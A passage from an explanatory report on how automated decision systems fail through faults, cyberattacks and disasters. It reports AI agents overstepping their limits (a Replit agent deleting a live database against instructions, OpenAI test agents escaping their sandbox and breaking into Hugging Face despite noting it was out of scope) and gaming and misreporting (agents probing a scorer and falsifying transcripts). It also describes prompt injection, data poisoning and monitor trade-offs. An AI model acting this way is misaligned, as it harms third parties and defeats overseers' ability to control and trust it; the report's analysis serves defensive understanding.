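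A long run of successes made the installation look safe. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* quotes Duffy as saying that L3Harris had done the same work "thousands of times". WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026) reports that 68 devices of the same model were already running. Those devices had worked under the conditions at their sites, which may not have included a faulty line. L3Harris was also slow to identify the problem. The Wall Street Journal reports that an FAA employee helped to identify El Dorado as the apparent source hours after the trouble began. In 2009, when a router upgrade by L3Harris's predecessor disrupted flights, a system meant to warn engineers about overloaded routers had failed.

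No investigator has publicly linked the ground stop or Microsoft's outage of 12 November to AI. Konkel (2026) reports in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* that officials saw no sign that the two were related. Both incidents are evidence about the infrastructure that automated decisions depend on. Any decision system needs data, which usually arrives over networks and shared services that its deployer does not run. A rent agency that replaced its scoring model with a much better one could still be unable to pay anyone on a day when its network failed.

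### When the alarms go quiet

The operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, spent much of the afternoon of 14 August 2003 without working alarms and did not know it. Operators cannot watch thousands of switches and voltages themselves, so their computers sound an alarm when one changes. FirstEnergy's alarm program stalled while processing an event, but the rest of the system kept collecting accurate readings. The operators took the absence of alarms to mean nothing was wrong.

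| Time | Computers | Power lines |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | Last valid alarm arrives; the alarm program stalls soon after | |
| 14:32 | | A neighbouring utility calls about a line that briefly shut off; FirstEnergy has no record of it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails and a backup takes over | |
| 14:54 | The backup fails | |
| 15:05 | | A first major line touches a tree and shuts down |
| 15:08 | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen | |
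| 15:32 | | A second line fails |
| 15:41 | | A third line fails |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working | |

The backup server failed because the alarm program was still stalled when it moved there. This was a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent systems. A second server protects against hardware failure, but it offers little protection against a software fault if it runs the same program in the same state.

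FirstEnergy's staff had the information they needed, but it did not reach the right people. When the servers failed, they automatically paged the technicians, who did not tell the control room. After the restart, the technicians saw that the server and its programs were running and assumed that the alarms were too, without checking with an operator. Meanwhile, neighbouring utilities and grid coordinators were phoning the operators about lines in trouble, but at first the operators trusted their screens, which showed no alarms, over the callers.

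The alarm program had failed before, but never in this way, and the technicians did not recognise the problem. The system had no alarm for a failure of the alarm program itself. Engineers can add one by having the program send a regular signal to a separate device, which sounds a warning when the signal stops. The technicians had learned of the problem by 15:42 and considered restarting the whole system. They decided against it because a restart would have left the operators with even less information while the grid was precarious.

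The harm came from a failure to make a decision. The US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. That would have meant deliberately cutting off some customers to protect the rest, and operators were unlikely to do that while they believed the system was healthy. About 50 million people lost power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*.

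*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the industry's reliability body, attributed the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. That is right about responsibility, since people let trees grow into the lines and chose to run an alarm system that could fail silently. But the stalled program still matters to anyone designing a control room, because it hid the consequences of those choices for 88 minutes.

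### A model outside its training conditions

A learned model's estimates may be poor when new cases differ from the ones it learned from, so it can make wrong decisions even without a stalled program, bad setting or coding error.

Suppose the bank from the earlier loan example estimates the probability of repayment as p = 1/(1 + e^(1 − 0.8s)), where s is the customer's monthly surplus in thousands of dollars. Customers in the training data had surpluses between 0 and 5. At s = 4 the formula gives 0.90, the bank's cut-off. A new applicant has a surplus of 10 because she is selling her possessions before moving abroad. The formula gives her a probability of 0.999, which is closer to certainty than its estimate for any customer in the training data, even though the bank has never seen a customer like her. Many neural networks can be similarly overconfident far from their training data.

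The bank could catch this applicant by sending any application with a surplus above 5 to a loan officer. That check doesn't help when applicants look ordinary but have become less likely to repay. Suppose a recession reduces the repayment rate for people with a certain profile from 95% to 85%. Using the earlier figures for gains and losses, the bank goes from making an average of $100 on each of these loans to losing an average of $100, while the model's estimate stays at 0.95.

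Tests before launch usually miss this error because developers test the model on cases held back from the same data, which also predate the recession. The error then lasts at least until the bank sees how the loans turn out. If defaults take six months to show up and the bank makes 1,000 of these loans a month, it will have made 6,000 of them, at an expected loss of $600,000, before it has any evidence from repayments. The bank may never discover which applicants the model wrongly refused, because it does not find out whether they would have repaid.

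In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it was raising too many false alarms after the pandemic changed the hospital's mix of patients. Staff could see the false alarms, but they would probably have taken longer to notice if the change had made the model miss cases instead.

### AI tools that change live systems

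Knight's technician and the router installer in Arkansas changed live systems by hand. Companies now give some of that work to AI agents, which can write code, run commands and alter databases.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones. An agent working on a test copy can then make the same bad decision without touching the real records.

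Amazon's best-known case is more disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes in December, and that the agent chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The newspaper said the resulting interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It said the event affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in a single region. It denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage at the cloud business, and said it had since introduced safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

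Amazon is right that the permissions mattered, but the agent was also at fault. In terms of Srivastava and Sah's equation, the agent's choice to delete a working environment was the failure, and the excess permission let that failure cause harm. An engineer with the same permission could have made the same choice, but most would hesitate before deleting a live service to fix a problem in it.

An AI tool can also contribute to an outage without touching the system. After a series of problems with its shopping site in early 2026, Amazon said that none of the incidents it had reviewed involved code written by AI and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that a tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. A person made the change and the permissions may have been sensible, so restricting what the tool could do would not have prevented the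 incident.

These few incidents cannot show whether agents break live systems more often than engineers do. Comparing the two would require knowing how many changes each makes, what share go wrong and how difficult the work is. Companies that let agents change live systems could collect those figures from their deployment logs, if the logs record whether a person or an agent made each change.

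## How cyberattacks reach an automated decision

Ordinary use triggers a software fault only by chance, but an attacker can search for the fault and choose when to trigger it. A record of trouble-free use is therefore even weaker evidence of safety when a system may be attacked. If a system goes wrong in only one case in a million, normal use may never produce that case, but an attacker who knows about it can submit it on the first try. Attackers can interfere at any stage of a decision, from the data a system takes in to the records a supervisor checks afterwards.

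### False inputs and poisoned training data

The simplest attack is to give the software false information without altering the software itself. If a claimant sends the rent agency a forged payslip, the software applies its rules correctly, but to a false income. The clerk who reviews the case sees a complete file and a correct calculation. She can catch the forgery only by comparing the payslip with a source the claimant does not control, such as tax records.

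Power grid operators check for bad readings by comparing their meters. If 100 megawatts enter a substation and the meters show only 80 leaving, the software flags the gap. This check catches a broken meter, but it can miss an attacker who alters several readings so that they still add up. The control software then acts correctly on false readings, and the operator sees nothing wrong because her screen uses the same meters. False warnings of a nuclear attack are the most serious form of this problem.

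An attacker who can alter a model's training data can change how the model treats a whole group of cases. Suppose the bank from the earlier loan example trains its model on a million past loans, including 1,000 to customers with a certain profile, of whom 850 repaid. The model estimates their probability of repayment at 0.85, below the 0.9 cut-off, so the bank refuses them. If an attacker adds 600 fake records of such customers repaying, the apparent repayment rate rises to 1,450 out of 1,600, or 0.906. The bank then lends to anyone with that profile, including the attacker's accomplices, at an expected loss of $100 a loan.

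The invented records make up only 0.06% of the data, so the model's overall accuracy hardly changes. If developers test it on cases held back from the same data, those cases will also include invented records, which will seem to confirm the false rate. Rare profiles are easier to poison because the attacker needs fewer fakes. For a profile with 100 genuine records instead of 1,000, 60 would be enough.

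Many AI systems also look up documents while they work, and an attacker can tamper with these documents without touching the training data. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical grid operator whose AI assistant consults manuals and supplier notices. An attacker corrupts one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action. An operator short of time may accept it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools may then reuse the bad information, which slows the recovery.

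### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of recruiters who use a language model to score CVs. An applicant adds hidden text to his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The recruiter sees a favourable result and a CV that looks normal.

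The attack works because a language model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's CV as a single stream of text and answers by predicting what comes next. Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers can fix that by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models don't separate instructions from data internally, so David C thinks developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

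*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested how often these attacks succeed. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, they had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email leads the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. A log of the agent's actions would reveal the problem, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for most users to check.

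About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers often lack these advantages, so the competition gives an upper bound on the success rate per attempt for one-step attacks like these. But real attackers can try many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 500 emails would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one attack will probably resist close copies of it, but even the lowest rate in the competition is too high for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages and can move money.

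Companies have released newer models since then, but more capable models are not necessarily safer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and resistance to attack.

Developers have tried filtering out suspicious text, training models to prioritise their real instructions, and marking which parts of the input are data. All three can reduce the share of attacks that succeed. But Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 research by Nasr and others in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past systems with no previously reported successful attacks. A filter that blocks every older attack in a test may therefore still fail against new ones.

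No available product fully prevents prompt injection, and David C warns buyers to beware of any that claims to "stop" it. He recommends ordinary software controls on what the model can do, so that a model reading a stranger's email has no more authority than the stranger. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool if an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published guidance on adopting AI agents carefully. CISA (2026) lists agents gaining too much access, unexpected behaviour and gaps in accountability among the risks.

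### Stolen and excessive permissions

An attacker who steals a valid login can change one decision, or the rule behind thousands, without having to deceive the decision software. The log will show the change as made by an authorised user.

People can misuse a portal even when its software works properly. In July 2017 Guardian Australia reported that a seller on the dark web was offering Australians' Medicare card numbers for about A$30 each. The minister responsible thought ordinary crime was a more likely explanation than a breach of the department's systems. The government's review examined the portal that health professionals use to look up card numbers, and recommended tighter limits on bulk requests and unused accounts. People also use Medicare cards to prove their identity, so a stolen number can lead another organisation to base a decision on false information.

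AI agents can acquire more access than anyone intended. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), an opinion article, describes "autonomy creep", in which staff grant an agent a permission for one job and the agent keeps it for every other job. The article names no organisations where this has happened and doesn't show how common it is, but the same problem is familiar among employees who change posts and keep their old access. A supervisor who approves each new permission separately may never see what the permissions allow in combination.

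The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 shows how attackers can use stolen access to disrupt physical equipment. According to the US government's alert, the attack cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional distribution companies. The attackers had obtained login details in advance and used remote-access software to open circuit breakers at substations. They struck the three companies within 30 minutes of each other. Operators in one control room saw the cursor moving but could no longer control it.

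The operators saw the attack happen but could not stop it. The attackers also wiped computers and damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers again from their desks. Crews drove to the substations and closed them by hand, which restored power within about six hours. The companies restored power this quickly because the equipment could still be worked manually and they had staff who knew how. Two months later, they were still operating with restricted control systems.

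### Tampered software and blocked services

An attacker can also alter a program before it reaches the organisation that will use it. The organisation's staff then install the attacker's code, which looks like a routine update from a trusted supplier and can change any decision the program makes. The second check that might have saved Knight Capital would not help, because it compares the installed copy with the intended one, and here the intended copy is already corrupt. Thapa and colleagues warn that a compromised component can expose many otherwise independent organisations at once.

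In July 2026 an AI agent under test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, placed its own software in an internal software store under the name of a trusted package, according to OpenAI's technical report. It did this during the larger intrusion described below. Another computer requesting the package could have received and run the agent's version, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

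Other attacks stop a system from making any decisions. Change Healthcare, part of the US company UnitedHealth, passed insurance claims and coverage checks between pharmacies, doctors, hospitals and insurers. UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that criminals got in on 12 February 2024 by using a stolen login to a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. On 21 February they encrypted Change Healthcare's systems, and the company disconnected them to contain the attack. Pharmacies could not confirm patients' coverage, and hospitals could not submit claims or get treatments approved in the usual way.

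The US health department lists 192.7 million people as affected, but that figure counts people whose data the attack exposed and is a poor guide to how many decisions it delayed. Two other figures are better guides. The federal agency that runs Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people, advanced more than $3.2 billion to hospitals, doctors and other providers while payments were disrupted. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. A supervisor can easily see that a service is down, but decisions that never happened are harder to find, because a patient who leaves the pharmacy without her medicine, for example, may not generate a claim for anyone to review.

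### Falsified displays and logs

People supervising an automated system usually see it through screens and logs that the system itself produces. An attacker who controls those can hide the signs of trouble that would prompt a supervisor to act.

Stuxnet, malicious software that researchers discovered in 2010, attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed how the controllers ran the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the control room's screens continued to show normal readings. One version also sent recorded readings to the controllers' own automatic protective program, misleading it in the same way as the human operators. Engineers therefore had reason to suspect faulty machines before they suspected their instruments.

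International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors counted about 4,900 centrifuges operating in Iran at the end of May 2009 and about 3,800 at the end of January 2010, although Iran had installed more in between. The agency did not attribute the fall to Stuxnet, and Iran's centrifuges often broke down for other reasons. Outside analysts estimated that the attack had destroyed about 1,000.

In 2003, FirstEnergy's alarms did not sound, but its operators had accurate readings, and calls from neighbouring utilities eventually indicated a problem. At Natanz, the readings themselves were false. An operator in that position needs an instrument whose signal does not pass through the compromised controller, such as a separate vibration sensor, and a rule for which reading to trust when the two disagree.

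### How AI has changed attackers' means

Attacks like those on Natanz and Ukraine took skilled teams months to prepare, and AI models can now do some of that work. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, measures the length of security task a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth a year. Its November 2025 estimate was a doubling every 8 months, or a little under threefold growth a year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted.

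AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network after being given initial access. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second attack, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The timed tasks understate what the models can do, because AISI limited how much text each model could process. But the results could also overstate it, because only six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the simulated networks were small and undefended. AISI does not claim that the models would do as well against a real organisation. Two months later, an intrusion that nobody had ordered provided evidence on that question.

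### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker had hijacked the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model also sold to customers.

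OpenAI had given the agents a set of security exercises called ExploitGym. In each one, an agent had to exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some were impossible as set. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but it let them download software from a shared internal store. The agents used the store to exchange messages, then exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, where they found logins that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. They combined these logins with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories.

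METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' messages and reasoning with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

Many agents had already generated the data they needed without solving the exercise. They inferred from a published paper that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the data. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI emphasizes their search for answers online more, though it also describes their interest in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

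OpenAI had delegated the choice of how to solve an exercise, but had given no authority to attack another company. Some of the agents' recorded reasoning noted that the target was probably out of scope, and they went ahead. OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene:

| Date | Agents' activity | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Leave messages in the store and reach the internet | An internal team notices some of it |
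| 26–27 June | Gain administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overload the store, which goes down | Staff block known weaknesses and resume testing |
| 8 July | Reach the internet again and set up a new message board | |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gain administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | An alert prompts staff to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
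| 20 July | | Staff connect the activity to the Hugging Face breach and notify the company |

Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It also acknowledges that the leaders who handled the early July outage did not understand the significance of the messages between agents, although an internal team had seen such activity in May.

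The agents also tampered with the evidence of what they had done. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages, in which the command shown differed from the one that ran. The agents were looking for ways to fool the scorer, and a human supervisor reading the same transcript would have been fooled too. The same problem arose at Natanz, but here the system under supervision falsified its own record.

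The evidence has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and covered mainly 7 to 13 July. It relied heavily on AI tools, which it describes as often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove confidential material from METR's report, though METR states that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. The tests also ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products, and the company says those safeguards would have flagged the behaviour.

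The incident therefore cannot show how often agents in ordinary use would behave like this, but it does show that agents can get into a real company's production systems, a question AISI's tests had left open. It also gives deployers a reason to examine the tasks they set. For example, a rent agency sets a milder version of an impossible exercise when it tells an agent to clear every claim by Friday, including claims with missing documents. The agency should give the agent an acceptable way to report that it cannot finish.

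### Does automation increase exposure to attack?

Automating decisions can increase the harm from a single cyberattack. In the earlier example, a clerk at the rent agency decides 40 claims a day and the software decides 10,000, so an attacker who controls the software's account can affect 250 times as many tenants. But matching the software's output would take 250 clerks, each with an account that could be stolen. If each account has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the agency has a 92% chance of losing at least one. Replacing the clerks with a single software account that is equally likely to be compromised cuts that chance to 1%.

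On these figures, an average of 100 claims a day are exposed either way (250 × 1% × 40 = 1% × 10,000 = 100), but automation replaces frequent small breaches with a rare one that exposes every claim. The agency might protect one account better than 250, which would lower the average. An AI agent that reads applicants' emails could raise it again, because anyone who can write to the agency could attempt a prompt injection without stealing a login.

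Defenders can use automation too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with spotting the July intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Its first attempt failed because the safety filters on the commercial AI models it tried could not distinguish the victim from an attacker and blocked the analysis. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

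This is the victim's own estimate from one incident, but software can plausibly sort thousands of log entries faster than people can. Detection alone does not end an attack, however. The intrusion spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a member of staff within minutes on any day. A faster detector would have made little difference to the delay at OpenAI, where a tool raised the alarm on 27 June. Staff interrupted the tests in early July but resumed them on 7 July, and they did not begin the final shutdown until 19 July, 22 days after the alarm.

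Software could also respond by itself, but false alarms make this risky. Suppose a monitor checks a million events a day, of which 10 belong to an attack. If it flags 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 84 hours of staff time a day. If the monitor instead blocked every account it flagged, it could lock out up to 1,000 legitimate users a day.

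In *When machines judge without knowing*, Patel and Weinbaum conclude from this kind of trade-off that AI should support human judgement in security, not replace it. They argue that software does not understand how much risk an organisation will tolerate or the harm a wrong response causes. But the people on call at OpenAI presumably understood both better than any monitor, and they let the test continue.

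Whether a person or an automated system should respond depends largely on how much harm an unnecessary stop would do. Pausing an internal test for a few hours does little harm, so OpenAI could have let an alert stop ExploitGym automatically and asked staff to approve the restart. At a rent agency, automatically freezing payments could harm tenants more than the attack would. The agency could let the monitor suspend changes to bank details and block new refusals, while existing payments continue during the investigation.

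## What natural disasters and infrastructure loss do to automated decisions

A fire, heatwave or power cut affects everything within its reach, whereas an attacker chooses a target. It can therefore affect the main system, its backup and the staff who would take over from both. Some systems stop because they lose power, their network or their data centre. Others keep running on signals that the event has corrupted. A system with sound software and signals can still meet conditions its designers did not plan for, often just as more people need a decision. Designers usually choose a system's safe state for ordinary faults, so it may not be safe in a disaster.

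### Losing the data centre

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving batteries out of a server room to separate them from the computers for safety. The official account, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026) by the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), records that all 709 government systems in the centre stopped and that full recovery took 95 days.

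The fire burned out only one server room. Staff shut down the remaining systems early the next morning and began restoring them only after repairing the cooling on the lower floors. The shutdown helped protect the surviving machines and their data, but people still had to wait for services. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure* reports disruption to mobile identity cards, public procurement and cremation bookings. Officials also lost the files on their shared drive, which had no backup. Some work could continue by hand. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully Operational* (2025), immigration officers checked and entered travellers' addresses themselves until the address service returned on 29 September.

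Running a system live at two sites lets one site carry on when the other fails, but none of the centre's systems ran this way. An official at one agency told the committee that the agency had asked in March 2024 for a backup for a top-priority system. The centre refused a month later because it had not yet settled its policy on such backups.

Live duplicates are expensive. The government's plan for 2026 allots 212 billion won to 13 of them, about 16 billion won each, and 94 billion won to 121 simpler backups, about 0.8 billion won each. The simpler backups copy a system's data to another site, where staff must then get the system running on other servers. The systems differ in size, so the comparison is rough, but when costs differ twentyfold, a government has to decide which services cannot wait. The committee proposes restoring the resident register within an hour, and internal documents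 and accounts within one to five days.

A second site helps only if it survives the event that disables the first. Guy's Hospital and St Thomas' Hospital in London, which belong to the same NHS trust, each had a data centre that served as the other's backup. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London reached 40°C, both failed. Guy's and St Thomas' (2023) published a review with a detailed timeline:

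| Time | Guy's data centre | St Thomas' data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 11:29 | First high-temperature alert, at 26°C | |
| 12:50 | Air conditioning fails | |
| 13:28 | | Remote monitoring of conditions cuts out |
| 13:30 | | Staff start hosing the cooling units, but have trouble connecting the hose |
| 14:10 | An engineer starts cooling the units; the room is at 45°C | |
| 14:16 | Room reaches 50.3°C | Room reaches 36.2°C; e-mail alerts stop |
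| 14:22 | | Reports arrive of numerous disk failures |

Remote monitoring at St Thomas' ran on the storage network that failed, so staff lost the monitoring when they most needed it. The data centre broke down even though its temperature never exceeded the manufacturer's limit of 40°C. The suspected cause is a combination of heat, dry air and old equipment, but the review could not establish how much each contributed.

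The failure took down most of the trust's clinical systems, including patient records, prescribing and test ordering. The trust's safe state was working on paper, which staff called the "Paper Hospital". Care continued, but with less information. For example, a paper chart lacks the warnings about allergies and clashing drugs that prescribing software commonly gives. Both rooms were back to normal temperatures by 17:20, but restoring the systems took weeks. In the two weeks to 31 July, the trust received 64% of its usual referrals and carried out 68% of its usual diagnostic tests. By January 2023, the review had found one case of moderate harm and none of serious harm.

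### Why two backups can fail together

The trust's plan worked only if the two centres failed for separate reasons. Engineers can account for shared causes with the beta-factor model, which nuclear safety analysts developed in the 1970s. It splits each unit's probability of failure, Q, into a part that affects that unit alone and a part that disables every unit at once. The shared part is a fraction β of the total. For two units,

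P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each data centre has a 0.01 probability of failing in a given period. If the failures are independent, β is 0 and the probability of losing both is 0.01², or 0.0001. If a tenth of failures are shared, β is 0.1 and the probability is 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. Losing both is then about 11 times as likely as it would be with independent failures, even though each centre's own probability of failing is still 0.01.

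| Data centres | Share of failures in common | Probability of losing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 0.00010 |
| Two | One in 10 | 0.00108 |
| Three | One in 10 | 0.00100 |
| Two | One in 100 | 0.00020 |

Moving the second data centre to a place with different weather, power lines and cooling equipment could help far more than adding a third in the same city, which barely helps.

β is hard to estimate because the estimate depends on records of past failures, and large disasters are rare. It is also an average over all conditions. The two London centres may have had few failures in common over an ordinary year, but on a day of record heat they shared most of the risk. The trust's review concluded that the trust could have foreseen this, since the sites were close together and forecasters had predicted the heatwave.

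### A few providers behind many decisions

The shared cause can also be a supplier. Suppose the rent agency scores claims with one company's model and keeps another company's model as a fallback. If both companies rent computers in the same data centre, a fire there could stop both models. The agency may not learn that they share a data centre until both fail, unless it asks each company where its model runs.

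Providers with no equipment in common can still fail together when demand is high. If two model providers of equal capacity each run at 70% and one goes down, its customers would push the other to 140% by switching all at once. An agency that tests its fallback on a quiet day would not see this problem.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, which also proposes a framework for planning fallbacks, Shelby (2026) points out that a single firm cannot see how many others rely on its provider. A survey by UK financial regulators, published in November 2024, found that about three quarters of firms in the sector used AI, and that general-purpose models accounted for about a sixth of the uses. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified dependence on a few suppliers of models and computing as a possible risk to the whole financial system. That risk includes wrong answers as well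 as outages. If a provider changes its model for the worse, its customers' systems still respond on time, so a monitor that checks only whether a service is running will not detect the problem.

A large provider may still be safer than what it replaces. South Korea plans to close the Daejeon centre by 2030 and move most non-secret data to commercial clouds. The move could lower each agency's risk of failure while raising the chance that many agencies fail together. The task force that advised on the plan included executives of Korean cloud companies, which stand to gain from it. But the case for leaving Daejeon is strong even without their advice, because the building is old, full and hard to protect against fire or earthquake.

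An agency or hospital that loses its systems can get help from its neighbours if they use different infrastructure. During the London outage, other hospitals took some of the trust's heart surgery and transplant patients because their systems were working. If all of them had depended on the same failed data centre, the trust would have had far fewer places to send those patients.

### Running on corrupted signals

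A system that keeps running on false data does not alert its users that they need another way to decide, the way an outage would.

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. They diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Four weeks later Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data used by the aircraft's flight controls. A high-energy particle can flip a stored digit from 0 to 1. If the number 3 is stored as eight binary digits and the first one flips, it becomes 131. Software that does not check for implausible jumps will act on the new value.

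About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix before they could carry passengers again. On most of them, engineers reinstalled an earlier version of the software in a few hours, which suggests that the newer version had weaker protection. An aircraft at the gate can safely stay there, as departing flights did during the FAA's ground stop. Because an aircraft in the air cannot stop, its computers have to reject the bad value and keep flying on good ones.

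Some space-weather researchers doubted that the sun was responsible, because solar activity that day was unremarkable. They suggested a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. Forecasters can warn airlines of a solar storm, but cosmic rays arrive all the time, so protection against them has to be built into the aircraft.

A solar storm in May 2024 corrupted signals over a much wider area. US forecasters rated it G5, the highest level on their scale, which no storm had reached since 2003. It arrived while many North American farmers were planting maize with tractors that steer themselves by satellite navigation, often to within a few centimetres. This accuracy depends on a fixed base station nearby, which compares its known position with the one it calculates from the satellites and sends the tractor a correction. The correction is reliable only if the upper atmosphere delays the satellite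 signals by nearly the same amount at both places. During the storm the delay varied sharply over short distances, so the corrections could be wrong.

Many farmers stopped work, which was safe but lost them time in a short planting season. For those who had kept going, the errors remained after the storm. LandMark Implement, a John Deere dealer in Kansas and Nebraska, warned customers that the rows they had planted might not be where their tractors' saved maps showed them. A tractor that followed such a map later in the season could drive over the crop, even with a perfect satellite signal. Deployers therefore need to check the records a system made during a disturbance before letting the system rely on them.

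### When stopping blocks the road

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

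A backlog like this can build up quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 20. If a blackout raises the number to 90, the queue grows by 30 a minute. After 20 minutes, 600 requests are waiting, and the next car will wait 10 minutes for an answer even though the staff are working at full capacity and every car is following its instructions.

The Voice, a San Francisco newspaper, reports that Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area, involving just over 800 cars at most. Waymo had resisted disclosing the number, claiming it was a trade secret, and a judge reprimanded the company. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars themselves. That seems right, although Waymo chose to design the cars to request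 confirmation. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages. It broke down in this one, when hundreds of cars requested confirmation on the same day.

A driverless car that waits in a junction rather than at the kerb can block a fire engine. San Francisco told the state regulator about three events in which driverless cars directly affected its fire department's response. It also described long waits for emergency dispatchers, but cautioned that its records could not give a complete picture. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo apologised at a later hearing and said the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline for emergency crews. Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on those crews to move its stopped cars.

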